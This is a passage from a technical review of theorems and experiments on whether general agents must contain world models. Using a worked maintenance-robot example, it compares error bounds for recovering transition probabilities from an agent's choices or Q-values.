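|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.3 and ten trials, the bound is about 0.145 for a perfect agent and 0.205 for an agent with δ = 0.5, while the actual errors in the example are zero and at most 0.1, respectively. The bound is loose because Chebyshev's inequality holds for every possible distribution, and the binomial has thinner tails than most. For a nearly perfect agent and many trials, Richens and colleagues also derive a sharper approximation, with one error term that shrinks like δ/√n and another that shrinks like 1/n. Their published algorithm subtracts a half from k\* before dividing, which would give 0.25 here but hardly matters with many trials.

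An observer who doesn't know p can't evaluate the bound exactly, but can use the worst case, p = 1/2. For ten trials, the bound is then 0.158 for a perfect agent and 0.224 for an agent with δ = 0.5.

The observer recovers the whole table by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. Nayebi puts the number of diagnostic goals on the order of n|A||S|², where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 entries in its table, so even one this small requires thousands of goals. The agent must understand these goals, though it need not have practised them.

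A different set of either-or goals can extract more from the same agent. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, make the agent choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. For the older machine, exactly three successes (0.267) are more likely than exactly two (0.233) or exactly four (0.200). A perfect agent's choices then place p between 3/11 and 4/11, and the midpoint is 0.318. Written in terms of trials, and for δ below 0.5, their bound is

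|p̂ − p| ≤ 1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ)

For the perfect agent this comes to 0.045 instead of 0.145. In their own experiment, they calculate an error bound of 0.67% for n = 100, compared with 5.31% from the older formula. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because n counts trials in their algorithm but sub-goals in the older formula, and each trial needs two sub-goals.

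A weakness of the new bound is that its second term does not shrink as the number of trials increases. With many trials, neighbouring counts are almost equally likely, so an agent that may make small mistakes can pick the wrong one over a wide range. With 1,000 trials, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.25, the new bound is about 0.106 and the old one about 0.017. Comparing "at most" with "more than" is better for error-prone agents with long horizons, though comparing exact counts is better for very reliable ones.

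### Long goals and high failure rates

In the bound of Richens and colleagues, the number of trials m and the failure rate δ appear only in the product m(1 − δ), so extra trials can make up for a worse agent. The bound is the same for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 over 100 trials as for a perfect agent over 10.

This is surprising, since an agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal agent. But it may light the wrong lamp only when that lamp has at least a one-in-eleven chance of success. With ten trials and p = 0.3, this lets it switch anywhere from 1 to 5, so the estimate could be off by 0.2. With 1,000 trials, the number of successes nearly always falls close to 300, so the agent must switch somewhere between roughly 280 and 320, and the estimate is off by about 0.02 at most. The range of permitted mistakes grows only in proportion to the square root of m,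 so it shrinks as a fraction of m.

However, the agent has to keep the same failure rate at the greater depth, and small misjudgements can raise that rate much more when goals are longer. Suppose a robot acts as if repairs worked 35% of the time when the true figure is 30%. With ten trials it lights the right lamp at every threshold, so its failure rate on these goals is zero. With 1,000 trials it expects about 350 successes, so at k = 340 it lights the red lamp. The real chance of more than 340 successes is about 0.3%, so the robot's failure rate on that goal is above 0.99. To keep a fixed failure rate as goals get longer, an agent therefore needs increasingly accurate knowledge of its environment, as the theorem implies.

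Lu and colleagues go further and prove that some agents cannot meet this demand at every depth. If a deterministic policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and is not optimal, then for any δ below one there is some depth at which it does worse than δ permits. The result leaves out agents with memory, which the original theorem includes, but it is still a good reason to doubt that any real agent has a single failure rate for goals of every length. Someone who has measured δ on short goals therefore can't simply put a large n into the formula.

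### Rare transitions

An estimate with a small absolute error can still fail to distinguish a rare event from an impossible one. Suppose one repair attempt in a hundred starts a fire, and the observer uses the same procedure to estimate the chance of a fire. Ten attempts pass without a fire about 90% of the time, so a perfect agent bets on "at most zero fires" straight away, and the estimate is p̂ = 0. The agent would make exactly the same choices if fires were impossible.

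The bound holds, since the error is 0.01 and the bound is about 0.03. But the bound is three times the probability of a fire, so the observer learns very little about fires from it. A perfect agent chooses as if fires never happened until at least one fire is more likely than none, which takes 69 trials, or a goal of depth 139. An agent with δ = 0.5 may keep betting against any fire until there are 110 trials. If an accident happens once in a million attempts, even a perfect agent would choose as if it never happened until there were almost 700,000 trials.

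The estimate is exact for impossible and certain transitions, even for a bad agent. If p = 0, "more than k successes" can never happen, so no agent with a failure rate below one would choose that goal, and the estimate is zero. By the same reasoning, the estimate is one when p = 1. But an observer who gets an estimate of zero can't tell whether the transition is impossible or just too rare for that number of trials. So the agent may know that repairs occasionally start fires without its choices between these goals showing it.

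### Testing the procedure on small agents

Richens and colleagues tried the approach on simulated agents, using simpler goals than those in the proof. The observer first finds out whether the agent treats one success or one failure as more likely, which shows whether p is above or below one half. The later goals are unbroken runs of successes or failures. For the older machine, where failure is more likely, the agent chooses between ten failures in a row and k successes in a row. The chance of ten failures is 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028. The chance of two successes is 0.09 and of three is 0.027, so a perfect agent switches to the ten failures at k = 3. As before, the observer lowers the switch point by a half, to 2.5, and solves p^2.5 = (1 − p)¹⁰, which gives an estimate of about 0.28.

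The environment had 20 states, five actions and randomly generated transition probabilities, with at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. Each agent learned from a record of 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each length. The procedure then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table shows the average error in these estimates for some of the settings.

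| Greatest goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

More experience reduced the error throughout, while deeper goals reduced it only up to a depth of about 200. Beyond that depth, the error stayed near 0.155 for the least experienced agents and 0.031 for the most experienced.

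The plateau occurs because the error that remains at great depth is essentially the error in the agent's own model. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience, stored the estimates as an explicit model, and planned with that model. When it had to choose between two runs of outcomes, it computed which one was more likely under its model. Deeper goals let the procedure recover the agent's stored estimates more precisely, but they could not correct those estimates. With 500 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action, an agent had tried each combination about five times on average, so its estimates were bound to be poor.

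So the experiment tests the recovery procedure, not whether agents trained without a model acquire one. Richens and colleagues put a model into each agent and showed that they could recover it from the agent's choices alone. That is useful to know, but because every agent was given a model, the results aren't evidence that capable agents develop models by themselves. The experiments of Lu and colleagues don't provide that evidence either, since their agents also plan with an explicit model, estimated from random movement. A more informative test would run the procedure on one of the existing agents that were trained, without a model, to follow arbitrary multi-step instructions.

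In the experiment, the agents had a failure rate of one on some goals at every level of experience and every depth. The theorem's bound is infinite at that failure rate, yet the recovered models were fairly accurate. Goals about long runs show how this can happen. Suppose an agent believes p = 0.35 when the truth is 0.3, and it has to choose between 100 failures in a row and 41 successes in a row. If p were 0.35, the successes would be very slightly more likely, so the agent chooses them. In reality they are about a million times less likely than the failures, and the agent's failure rate on this goal is 0.999999. But its switch point still gives an estimate close to 0.35, which is off by only about 0.05.

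When goals are long, the worst-case failure rate is thus a very harsh measure of an agent's knowledge, and the average failure rate over many goals seems to be a better one. Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals at a given average failure rate, and the models recovered from these agents were more accurate, roughly in line with the square-root scaling in the theorem. The experiment showed this only for simulated agents, but Nayebi has since proved a version of the theorem for average failure rates.

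### What these goals test

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that after the first action, an agent can pursue the diagnostic goals optimally by choosing its actions at random. A robot that chooses every later action by rolling a die will eventually wander into F and attempt a repair there, and with unlimited time it will do so ten times. Each attempt works with chance p, as it would for an expert. So the robot has the best possible chance of success on every diagnostic goal, as long as it lights the right lamp first.

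The theorem's measure of performance doesn't depend on how long this takes. Suppose the robot could reach F only by making 100 correct choices in a row between two doors, with any mistake sending it back to the start. Moving at random, it would need more than 10³⁰ steps on average, but it would still reach F with probability one, so its performance would be flawless by that measure.

The goals therefore test whether the agent can judge which of two events is more likely, not whether it can navigate or carry out a plan. An agent could pass with a die and a list of which lamp to light for each transition and threshold. It would be useless as a maintenance robot, but its list would contain the transition probabilities almost by construction, because the bets are only about those probabilities.

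*General agents need world models* shows that if an agent does well at *every* goal up to some depth, then it does well at the diagnostic ones, and those determine the transition table. This is narrower than the claim in a lay summary of the paper, where Richens and colleagues take the result to imply that there is "no capability without understanding". The proof requires the agent to be good at only a small family of goals, which makes the theorem stronger in one respect but also makes ordinary competence weaker evidence of a world model than one might expect. A robot could be excellent at keeping machines running and have no idea whether three or four of its next ten repairs will work, because nobody ever rewarded it for knowing. Its success at maintenance wouldn't show that it meets the theorem's condition, so someone would have to test it on the diagnostic goals themselves.

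Deadlines make this proof harder. In practice, an agent plausibly has to be quick and needs knowledge of the environment to be so, but that is a different argument. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for taking time might make his extension to partially observed environments false. The diagnostic goals can also mislead the observer when the agent sees everything. Suppose that reaching a goal is worth 10% less for every step it takes. After a failed repair, the robot can try again at once. After a successful one, it first has to break the machine, which takes about five steps on average. Because successes add more time, an impatient robot is more inclined to choose the green lamp. With ten trials and p = 0.3, a perfect but impatient robot switches at k = 2 instead of 3, and the observer estimates 0.2.

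The robot is still choosing correctly, but its choice of lamp now depends on both how quickly running machines break down and how often repairs work, and the observer cannot separate the two with this goal alone. Some other set of goals might still separate them. But the original proof relies on the agent having unlimited time, which lets it ignore everything about its environment except the one probability the observer is trying to find.

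## How many goals, and how distant, does it take to reveal a model?

An observer needs thousands of diagnostic goals to recover a whole transition table, but most agents have far fewer, and some have only one. Suppose a robot's only goal is to leave a maze, and its reward for leaving starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% with each step it takes to reach the exit. The *value* of a cell is the reward the robot can expect when starting from that cell if it acts as well as possible. Here it is 0.9ᵈ, where d is the distance to the exit in steps.

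In one cell of this maze, the left door leads to cell A and the right door to cell B. Both cells are two steps from the exit. A second maze is identical except that the left door leads to B and the right door to A. Every cell is the same distance from the exit in both mazes, so the values and best moves are also the same. Even an observer who knew all the robot's values and choices could not tell which maze it had learned. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that such values show whether a move brings the robot closer to its goal, but not where the move leads.

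This ambiguity is called *value equivalence*. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) defines two models as equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they yield the same Bellman updates. A Bellman update computes the value of acting in a state from the values of possible next states. Grimm treats the ambiguity as an advantage, because an agent with limited memory can ignore whatever makes no difference to its task. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), models built on this principle can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity. MuZero learns a model of this kind, so even an explicit model may leave out much of the world. But Grimm also shows that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true model is left.

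### How much one optimal policy reveals

A policy for a single goal still rules out many environments. To measure how many, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, imagine an observer who at first considers every possible transition table equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is best for some known reward, which depends only on the state and is not the same in all states. They prove that this conveys exactly

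|S| log₂ |A| bits

of information about the environment, where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and one bit is enough to halve the possibilities. The figure is the same for every such reward, and for agents that maximise a total over a fixed period, a discounted total or a long-run average.

The proof first shows that almost every environment has exactly one best policy. The difference in performance between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Ties are therefore negligible.

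The rest follows by symmetry. Suppose policy 1 is best in some environment. In each state where policies 1 and 2 disagree, we swap the effects of the two actions they choose. Policy 2 now has the effects policy 1 had before, so it is best in the new environment. The swap is reversible and preserves volume, so each policy is best in an equal share of all environments. There are |A| to the power |S| policies, so learning which one is best shrinks the set of possible environments by that factor.

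An environment with three states and two actions, like the maintenance robot's first one, has eight policies, so learning which is best gives three bits of information. Its transition table has 12 independent numbers. The simulated environments of Richens and colleagues, with 20 states and five actions, have 1,900 independent numbers, and the best policy for one goal gives about 46 bits. Each further goal can add at most another 46. Getting an average of even one bit per number would therefore require the best policies for at least 41 goals.

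The figure also equals the number of bits needed to write the policy down, which is the most that any policy could convey. It reaches this maximum because the observer starts with no idea which action does what. Someone who already expected repairs to fix machines would learn less from seeing a robot attempt one, and Harwood and colleagues prove that for other starting beliefs the figure is an upper limit. The maze with two equally good doors doesn't contradict their result, because the proof can ignore environments in which moves never fail, which have probability zero under the observer's starting beliefs. The result covers only optimal, deterministic policies without memory, and Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal ones to future work.

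### Agents that look one step ahead

More goals do not always reveal more about an agent's model if all of them are short. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal of the form "at the next step, be in one of these states", but is not guaranteed to be any good at longer ones. They prove that, given the agent's choices, any single transition probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

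In the proof, an observer records which action the agent takes for every state and every set of target states. In an environment where the actions make no difference, repairing and fetching both get the machine running with the same probability q. Every choice is optimal there, including the recorded ones. This is true for every q from 0 to 1, so the record can't rule out any value of q.

The argument depends on ties. In the imagined environment all actions are equally good, and the agent happens to break every tie the way the observer recorded. If the observer knew that the robot *strictly* preferred fetching, perhaps because it would give something up for the chance to fetch, that environment would be impossible, since fetching would have to be more likely to succeed than repairing. Even a choice that might be a tie rules out every environment in which the other action is strictly better.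 Richens and colleagues write that no procedure can "even partially determine" the transition probabilities from such a policy. This is true of each probability taken separately, but the choices do narrow down the table as a whole.

Knowing which action is more likely to meet a goal still reveals little about how likely either action is to meet it. Suppose fetching meets some one-step goal with chance 0.9 and repairing with chance 0.6. Mixing 1% of this environment with 99% of one in which every action meets the goal with chance 0.2 changes those chances to 0.207 and 0.204. The robot still strictly prefers to fetch, and the same mixture preserves its preferences for every other one-step goal, because all the differences shrink by the same factor. With a different second environment, the chances could be near 0.7 or 0.99. So the conclusion about individual probabilities barely changes even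 if the observer knows that there are no ties.

A one-step choice compares one unknown chance with another, so it provides no fixed scale for measuring either. In a diagnostic goal, both options depend on the same unknown chance, so the point at which the agent switches between them corresponds to a numerical value for that chance. An action with known, adjustable odds, such as a wheel of fortune, would also provide a scale for a one-step agent, but the observer in the theorem doesn't know any of the odds.

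### Recovering the table from an agent's estimates

An observer who can look inside the agent needs much less. Many model-free agents choose by estimating how much reward each action will bring. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a, g), is the total discounted reward that the agent expects for goal g if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Correct Q-values obey the Bellman equation, which separates the next step from everything after it:

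Q(s, a, g) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g), where M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. M(s′, g) is the worth of arriving in s′. It equals the reward r on arrival plus γ times the value V of continuing from there, where γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the maze).

Agents normally learn Q-values from experience of the transitions. Letcher and colleagues, who include Richens, solve the equation in the other direction. If the observer knows the rewards and can read the Q-values, and knows the policy that they assume, the only unknowns are the transition probabilities. The equation is linear in them. Putting the equations for all the goals together gives

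M P(s, a) = Q(s, a)

where M is now a matrix with a row for each goal and a column for each state, P(s, a) is the list of chances of each next state, and Q(s, a) is the list of Q-values for each goal.

Suppose a machine is either faulty (F) or running (R), and stays as it is unless the robot repairs it. A repair works with chance 0.6, which the observer doesn't know, and γ = 0.5. The robot has two goals. Under the first it earns 1 at every step that the machine is running, and under the second it earns 1 at every step that the machine is faulty. If its estimates are correct, the observer finds these numbers:

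| Goal | Worth of arriving in F | Worth of arriving in R | Q-value of a repair in F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine running | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Machine faulty | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Let x be the chance that a repair leaves the machine faulty and y the chance that it gets the machine running. The rows give 0.75x + 2y = 1.5 and 2x = 0.8, so x = 0.4 and y = 0.6. The first row alone would have been enough here, because x and y must add up to one.

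In general, the equations have a unique solution if M has full rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. This requires at least as many goals as states. Letcher and colleagues prove that with that many goals, M has full rank for almost every choice of rewards. M also nearly always has full rank when the goals are to reach each of the states, one goal per state. They give a three-state example in which M lacks full rank, but only if the discount factor is exactly 1/√2.

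Varying the agent's policy or how much it discounts future rewards can't replace varying its goals. Suppose an action takes the robot to one of three rooms that it can never leave, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step. The average reward is 1 per step whether the rooms' probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 or 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so both cases give the same Q-values for every policy and discount factor. Letcher and colleagues prove that changing the rewards doesn't help, because for any single set of rewards there are different transition tables with identical Q-values. A second goal that rewards only the middle room would distinguish 0.4 from 0.2.

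If nothing in the environment is random, one goal is usually enough. Each action leads to a single state, so the observer only has to find the state whose worth on arrival matches the Q-value. This works whenever no two states are worth the same. It fails in the maze because cells A and B tie, but adding a little random noise to each cell's reward would break the tie. If each action has at most N possible outcomes, N − 1 goals are enough for almost all rewards when the observer knows which outcomes are possible, and 2N − 1 are enough when it does not.

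Q-values contain far more information than choices do, since a choice shows only which Q-value is largest. The most extreme example is an agent that looks one step ahead. If it has a goal for each state, worth 1 on arrival, and γ = 0, then Q(s, a, g) equals p(g | s, a). Its Q-values are then the transition table, even though its choices don't bound any individual entry. Long goals are necessary only for an observer who must rely on choices. But to use Q-values, the observer needs access to the agent's internals, the agent must be a kind that learns Q-values, and the observer must know its rewards, which rules out agents with hidden goals.

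### How few goals are enough in practice

Richens and colleagues recovered models that they had built into their agents. Letcher and colleagues trained agents without giving them a model, so their experiments are better evidence that ordinary training can produce one. Their method, *P-learning*, starts with a guess at the transition probabilities and adjusts it until the agent's Q-values satisfy the Bellman equations as closely as possible. They solved the equations directly for small environments.

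One set of experiments used FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells in which the agent can move in four directions. The experiments tested a recovered model by using it to plan for two goals that the agent had never trained on.

| Version of FourRooms | How moves work | Training goals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Every move works | 1 | Exact model, optimal plans |
| Windy | Half of all moves veer off by 90 degrees | 4 | Plans within about 1% of the best possible reward |
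| Teleporting | Four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Plans within about 0.1% of the best possible reward |

The first two results relied on extra help. In the deterministic version, the rewards contained the random noise that breaks ties. In the windy version, the observer knew in advance that a move could end only in a neighbouring cell or the same one, which left five unknown probabilities per action instead of 68. The teleporting version had neither advantage and used 20 goals, far fewer than the 68 that the theorem requires. This was probably possible because only four cells behave randomly.

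Reacher is a harder test. It is a simulated arm with two joints, whose angles and speeds vary continuously, so the theory requires infinitely many goals of the kind used here. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on only four goals, each to bring the fingertip close to a particular point. The recovered model was very accurate. They used it to train new policies for goals unlike the original four, such as reaching a point twice as far from the centre or making both joints turn at a given speed, and these policies were close to optimal. The original rewards never depended directly on speed, but the Q-values had to take it into account because how soon the arm reaches a point depends on how fast it is already moving.

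The Q-values were rather poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, compared with 0.00012 for the recovered model. The two-state machine shows how poor Q-values can still yield an accurate model. Suppose the robot overestimates the value of a running machine as 3 instead of 2, and its other estimates are consistent with this mistake. Its Q-value for a repair is then 1.875 instead of 1.5, but the first row of the table still gives a success rate of 0.6. Training pushes neighbouring estimates to be consistent with one another, and P-learning relies on this consistency.

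However, some of the accuracy may come from the observer. When there are too few goals to determine the answer, basic P-learning keeps its initial guess about whatever the Q-values leave open. For Reacher, the recovered model was a neural network that started from the assumption that almost nothing changes from one step to the next, which is a sensible guess about a moving arm but doesn't come from the agent. An experiment with MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, raises the same concern. One agent trained on four positions and another on four speeds, and the two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues take this to mean that agents with very different goals can learn nearly the same model. But the two models shared most of their errors, which could easily come from the agents' identical design or from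 the recovery procedure used on both.

The best evidence that the recovered model depends on the agent is a comparison of Reacher agents with 42 network sizes, each trained ten times. The recovery procedure and initial guess were the same for all of them, so neither can explain why the models recovered from better agents were more accurate. The rank correlation between performance and accuracy was 0.98 (the paper reports −0.98 because it measures the model's error). However, larger networks tended to produce both better performance and more accurate models, so the correlation doesn't show that an agent needs an accurate model to perform well. It also comes from a single task.

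### Goals with only two alternatives

Observers who see only an agent's choices still need long goals, but the goals can be much simpler than those in the original proof. In that proof, each goal offers two options, and each option is a list of sequences of successes and failures. With 100 attempts, the two lists contain about 10³⁰ sequences in total. Cifuentes proves that two sequences per goal are enough, one of all successes and one of all failures. Richens and colleagues had already used goals like these in their experiments, but described the error bounds for them as weaker. Cifuentes shows that estimates from these goals can converge faster than the original bound.

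Suppose again that a repair succeeds with chance p = 0.3. The agent chooses between r successes in a row, which have chance pʳ, and m failures in a row, which have chance (1 − p)ᵐ. A perfect agent picks the successes when

r/m ≤ log(1 − p) / log p

The right-hand side is about 0.296 here. With m = 10, the agent switches between two and three successes, as in the earlier example, so the observer knows that the ratio is between 0.2 and 0.3 and that p is between about 0.245 and 0.302. With m = 100, the agent switches between 29 and 30 successes, so p must be between about 0.297 and 0.302.

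Ten times as many attempts made the range about ten times narrower, whereas the original bound would have shrunk only about threefold. In general, the error shrinks at least as fast as (log m)/m. The logarithm comes from small values of p, for which a small error in the ratio means a larger error in p. If the agent prefers m failures to even one success, the observer estimates p as zero, and this estimate is also off by at most roughly (log m)/m.

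Imperfect agents are less of a problem here than with the original goals, where they may switch at any of several neighbouring thresholds. With unbroken runs, each extra success required multiplies the chance by p. At p = 0.3, requiring one more success reduces the chance by 70%, so an agent with a failure rate just below one half can switch at most one step late. Cifuentes proves the faster rate for all failure rates below one half, using goals of depth up to 6m + 1, and suspects that the limit of one half only makes the proof easier.

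Revealing each transition still takes a number of goals proportional to m, but the agent has to be competent at fewer goals. There are doubly exponentially many goals of depth n, but only exponentially many with two alternatives.

The drawback is that the agent will almost never achieve these goals, whereas a correct bet on "at most k" or "more than k" wins at least half the time. When p = 0.3, a run of 100 failures has a chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and a run of 30 successes is even less likely. The robot would almost certainly fail whichever it chose, so it couldn't learn from the results that it had chosen badly. To choose well, it would need to have learned in some other way how often repairs work.

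## What if the agent randomises, sees only part of its environment, or succeeds only at some tasks?

The proofs about choices so far mostly assume an agent that always responds the same way to the same situation, observes the full state, and keeps to one failure rate across a whole family of goals. Real agents usually break at least one of these conditions. Common training methods such as PPO produce policies that pick actions at random from a learned distribution, robots see only what their cameras capture, and most agents are much better at some tasks than at others. Theorists have relaxed each of these conditions, but in each case the observer learns less or has to assume something else.

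### Agents that choose at random

A randomising robot may have no clean switch point. At a given threshold, it might light the green lamp 70% of the time and the red lamp 30%. In the extreme case, it tosses a fair coin for every diagnostic goal. If one lamp offers a chance x of success, the other offers 1 − x, so the robot's chance of success is ½x + ½(1 − x) = ½ whatever x is. The best possible chance is never above one, so the robot never falls short of it by more than half. Its failure rate is therefore 0.5, even though its choices contain no information about the environment. A robot that doesn't randomise can't guarantee this failure rate without such information, which is why the original theorem could allow a failure rate of 0.9.

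Cifuentes proves that any failure rate below one half is low enough. Let F be the chance of success with the better lamp, and let w be the probability that the robot lights the other one. The robot succeeds with chance (1 − w)F + w(1 − F). This must be at least (1 − δ)F, so

w ≤ δF/(2F − 1)

When F is close to one half, the right-hand side is above one, so it does not restrict which lamp the robot lights. When F is close to one, the robot can light the wrong lamp with probability at most about δ. It must favour the better lamp whenever F is above 1/(2(1 − δ)), which is 0.625 for δ = 0.2.

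Take the older machine again, with p = 0.3 and ten trials. The better lamp offers 0.62 at k = 2 and 0.65 at k = 3. A robot with δ = 0.2 must therefore favour red at k = 0 and 1 and green from k = 3 onwards, and it may favour either at k = 2. Green takes over for good at 2 or 3, so the estimate is 0.2 or 0.3. (Cifuentes actually uses the threshold just before the takeover, which lowers the estimate by 1/m.) The general bound is

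|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

For p = 0.3, δ = 0.2 and 1,000 trials, this comes to 0.022, compared with 0.016 for an agent that doesn't randomise. L grows without limit as δ approaches one half, but slowly, and the bound is only 0.044 at δ = 0.49.

Cifuentes attributes the limit of one half to the goals having only two options. A robot that guessed among ten mutually exclusive options could fall short by up to 90%, so goals with more options might reveal something about worse agents.

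Cifuentes also compares the weaker bound to primality testing, where a fast randomised test needs only elementary facts about arithmetic and the best-known deterministic test needs deeper ones. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because randomising is a good way to test for primes, but a robot that sees everything never does better by mixing the two lamps than by always lighting the better one. Mixing only makes its choices harder to interpret, since the observer needs the probability of each lamp instead of a single answer. Unless the robot reveals its probabilities, the observer has to set the same goal many times. A hundred repetitions are enough to estimate a probability to within about 0.1.

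### Failing on average

Nayebi allows randomising and also drops the worst-case failure rate, which small misjudgements can push close to one when goals are long. The theorem needs only a low *average* failure rate, δ̄, over all the diagnostic goals. The observer doesn't look for a switch but adds up the probabilities of the red lamp at every threshold:

p̂ = (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₘ − ½)/m

Here rₖ is the probability that the robot lights the red lamp at threshold k. A perfect robot lights red at every threshold below the median number of successes and at no other, so the sum of the rₖ equals the median. Suppose an imperfect robot lights red with probability 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 at thresholds 0 to 4, and never at higher thresholds. The sum is 3 and the estimate is 0.25, the same as for a perfect robot. The imperfect robot's average failure rate is about 0.04, and its worst is about 0.14.

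For the proof, Nayebi picks a margin γ between zero and one half and splits the thresholds into two groups. At some thresholds the better lamp's chance is below ½ + γ. The failure rate hardly restricts the robot there, but the number of such thresholds grows only with the square root of m. At all the others, the robot can light the wrong lamp with a probability of at most δ/c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). Averaged over the whole transition table, the error is therefore at most

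t/√m + δ̄/c, plus a term that shrinks like 1/m, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ))

With γ = ¼, this is about 1.73/√m + 1.5δ̄.

The second term doesn't shrink as the goals get longer, nor should it. With 1,000 trials, the robot whose model puts the success rate of repairs at 35% instead of 30% lights the wrong lamp only at thresholds between about 300 and 350, a twentieth of the total. Its average failure rate is therefore about 0.04, although its worst failure rate is close to one. The observer's estimate is off by about 0.05. The average failure rate is a far more sensible measure than the worst case because it is roughly as large as the mistake in the robot's model.

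It has its own weakness, though. A robot that always lights the green lamp, betting on "at most k successes" for every transition and every threshold, is wrong only when k is below about mp, which is a fraction p of the thresholds. The probabilities of all the possible next states add up to one, so the average entry in the table is 1/|S|. This robot's average failure rate is therefore no more than about 5% in an environment with 20 states and about 0.1% in one with 1,000. The theorem still holds, because the recovered model consists entirely of zeros, and these too are wrong by only 1/|S| on average. But a low average failure rate is impressive only if it is well below this robot's, which requires no knowledge of the environment. Nayebi rules out such one-sided sets of bets in the theorems about partial observability, but not in this one.

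### Goals about things the agent cannot see

Under partial observability, the agent's observations don't fully determine the state. For example, the maintenance robot's camera might show the same faulty machine whether or not an engineer is standing behind it. Cifuentes proves that the bound for randomising agents holds unchanged in this setting.

The proof uses the robot that lights the right lamp and then acts by rolling a die. This robot ignores its observations, so their quality doesn't matter. A blind robot has the same best chance of success with each lamp as one that sees everything. Randomness can also help a robot that sees only part of its environment. Suppose two rooms look identical, and the robot has to turn left in one and right in the other to get out. A robot that reacts in a fixed way to what it currently sees will make the same turn forever, while one that turns at random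 will eventually escape.

Surprisingly, a blind robot's choices apparently reveal the workings of a world it has never seen. This is possible because the goals refer to hidden states. "Succeed in at most three of the next ten repairs attempted in F" is a goal about the machine's real condition, so the robot can reach it without knowing that it has, and someone else has to judge whether it did. The theorem implies that if a blind robot lights the right lamps, its choices reveal the transition probabilities. It doesn't explain how the robot could have learned those probabilities, and presumably someone would have had to tell it.

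The result fails if goals can mention only what the robot observes. If every state looks the same, the robot's chance of reaching any such goal doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it can pursue these goals perfectly without knowing any of those probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme cases.

Nayebi instead asks only for predictions of what the agent will observe. A *test* T consists of a sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as a success. For example, the actions could be "repair, then wait", and the set could contain every sequence that ends with the sound of the machine running. Let p_T(h) be the chance that the test succeeds if the agent carries out the actions after history h. A list of these chances for many tests, called a *predictive state*, takes the place of the hidden state. The idea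 comes from earlier work on predictive-state representations, which showed that such a list is sufficient for control, and Nayebi wants to show that something like it is also necessary.

Each test becomes a bet in which the agent reports whether it expects the test to succeed, the prescribed actions follow, and the agent wins if it was right. The report has no effect on the environment. The bet ends after a fixed number of steps, whereas the original diagnostic goals need unlimited time.

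An agent with a low average failure rate on these bets must predict well when the two answers aren't close in probability. Suppose the average failure rate is 0.02, and in half of all the bets the better answer has at least a 0.75 chance of being right. Then the agent can give the worse answer on at most 6% of those bets. But this shows only whether each probability is above or below one half.

### Why even-odds bets are not enough

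Even many different bets can fail to pin down the exact probabilities, which the diagnostic goals did pin down. Nayebi gives a counterexample that works like a sealed machine. The machine is silent until the robot acts, then either hums forever or rattles forever, depending on a hidden fault and regardless of what the robot does. The chance of humming is 0.6 in one building and 0.9 in another.

Any test succeeds either in both cases, only if the machine hums, only if it rattles, or never. Its chance of success is then 1, 0.6, 0.4 or 0 in the first building, and 1, 0.9, 0.1 or 0 in the second. In both buildings, the best bet is that the test will succeed if humming would make it succeed, and fail otherwise. A perfect robot therefore makes the same bets in both buildings, on every test of any length. The same is true for any two chances of humming between one half and one.

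Longer tests don't help because the hidden fault never changes, so every later observation only repeats the first one. In a diagnostic goal, by contrast, every repair is a fresh trial, and the number of successes out of m can be used to measure p. Cifuentes's theorem doesn't apply to this machine because the machine can never return to its silent state.

The observer can solve this by offering the robot a choice between betting on the test and taking a ticket in a lottery with a known chance of winning, λ, and then varying λ. The observer had no such adjustable lottery in the original theorem. With ten lotteries, at λ = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect robot prefers the test to the six worst lotteries in the first building and to the nine worst in the second. The observer's estimate is the share of lotteries that the robot turns down, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively.

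For K lotteries and an average failure rate of δ̄, Nayebi proves that the average squared error is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

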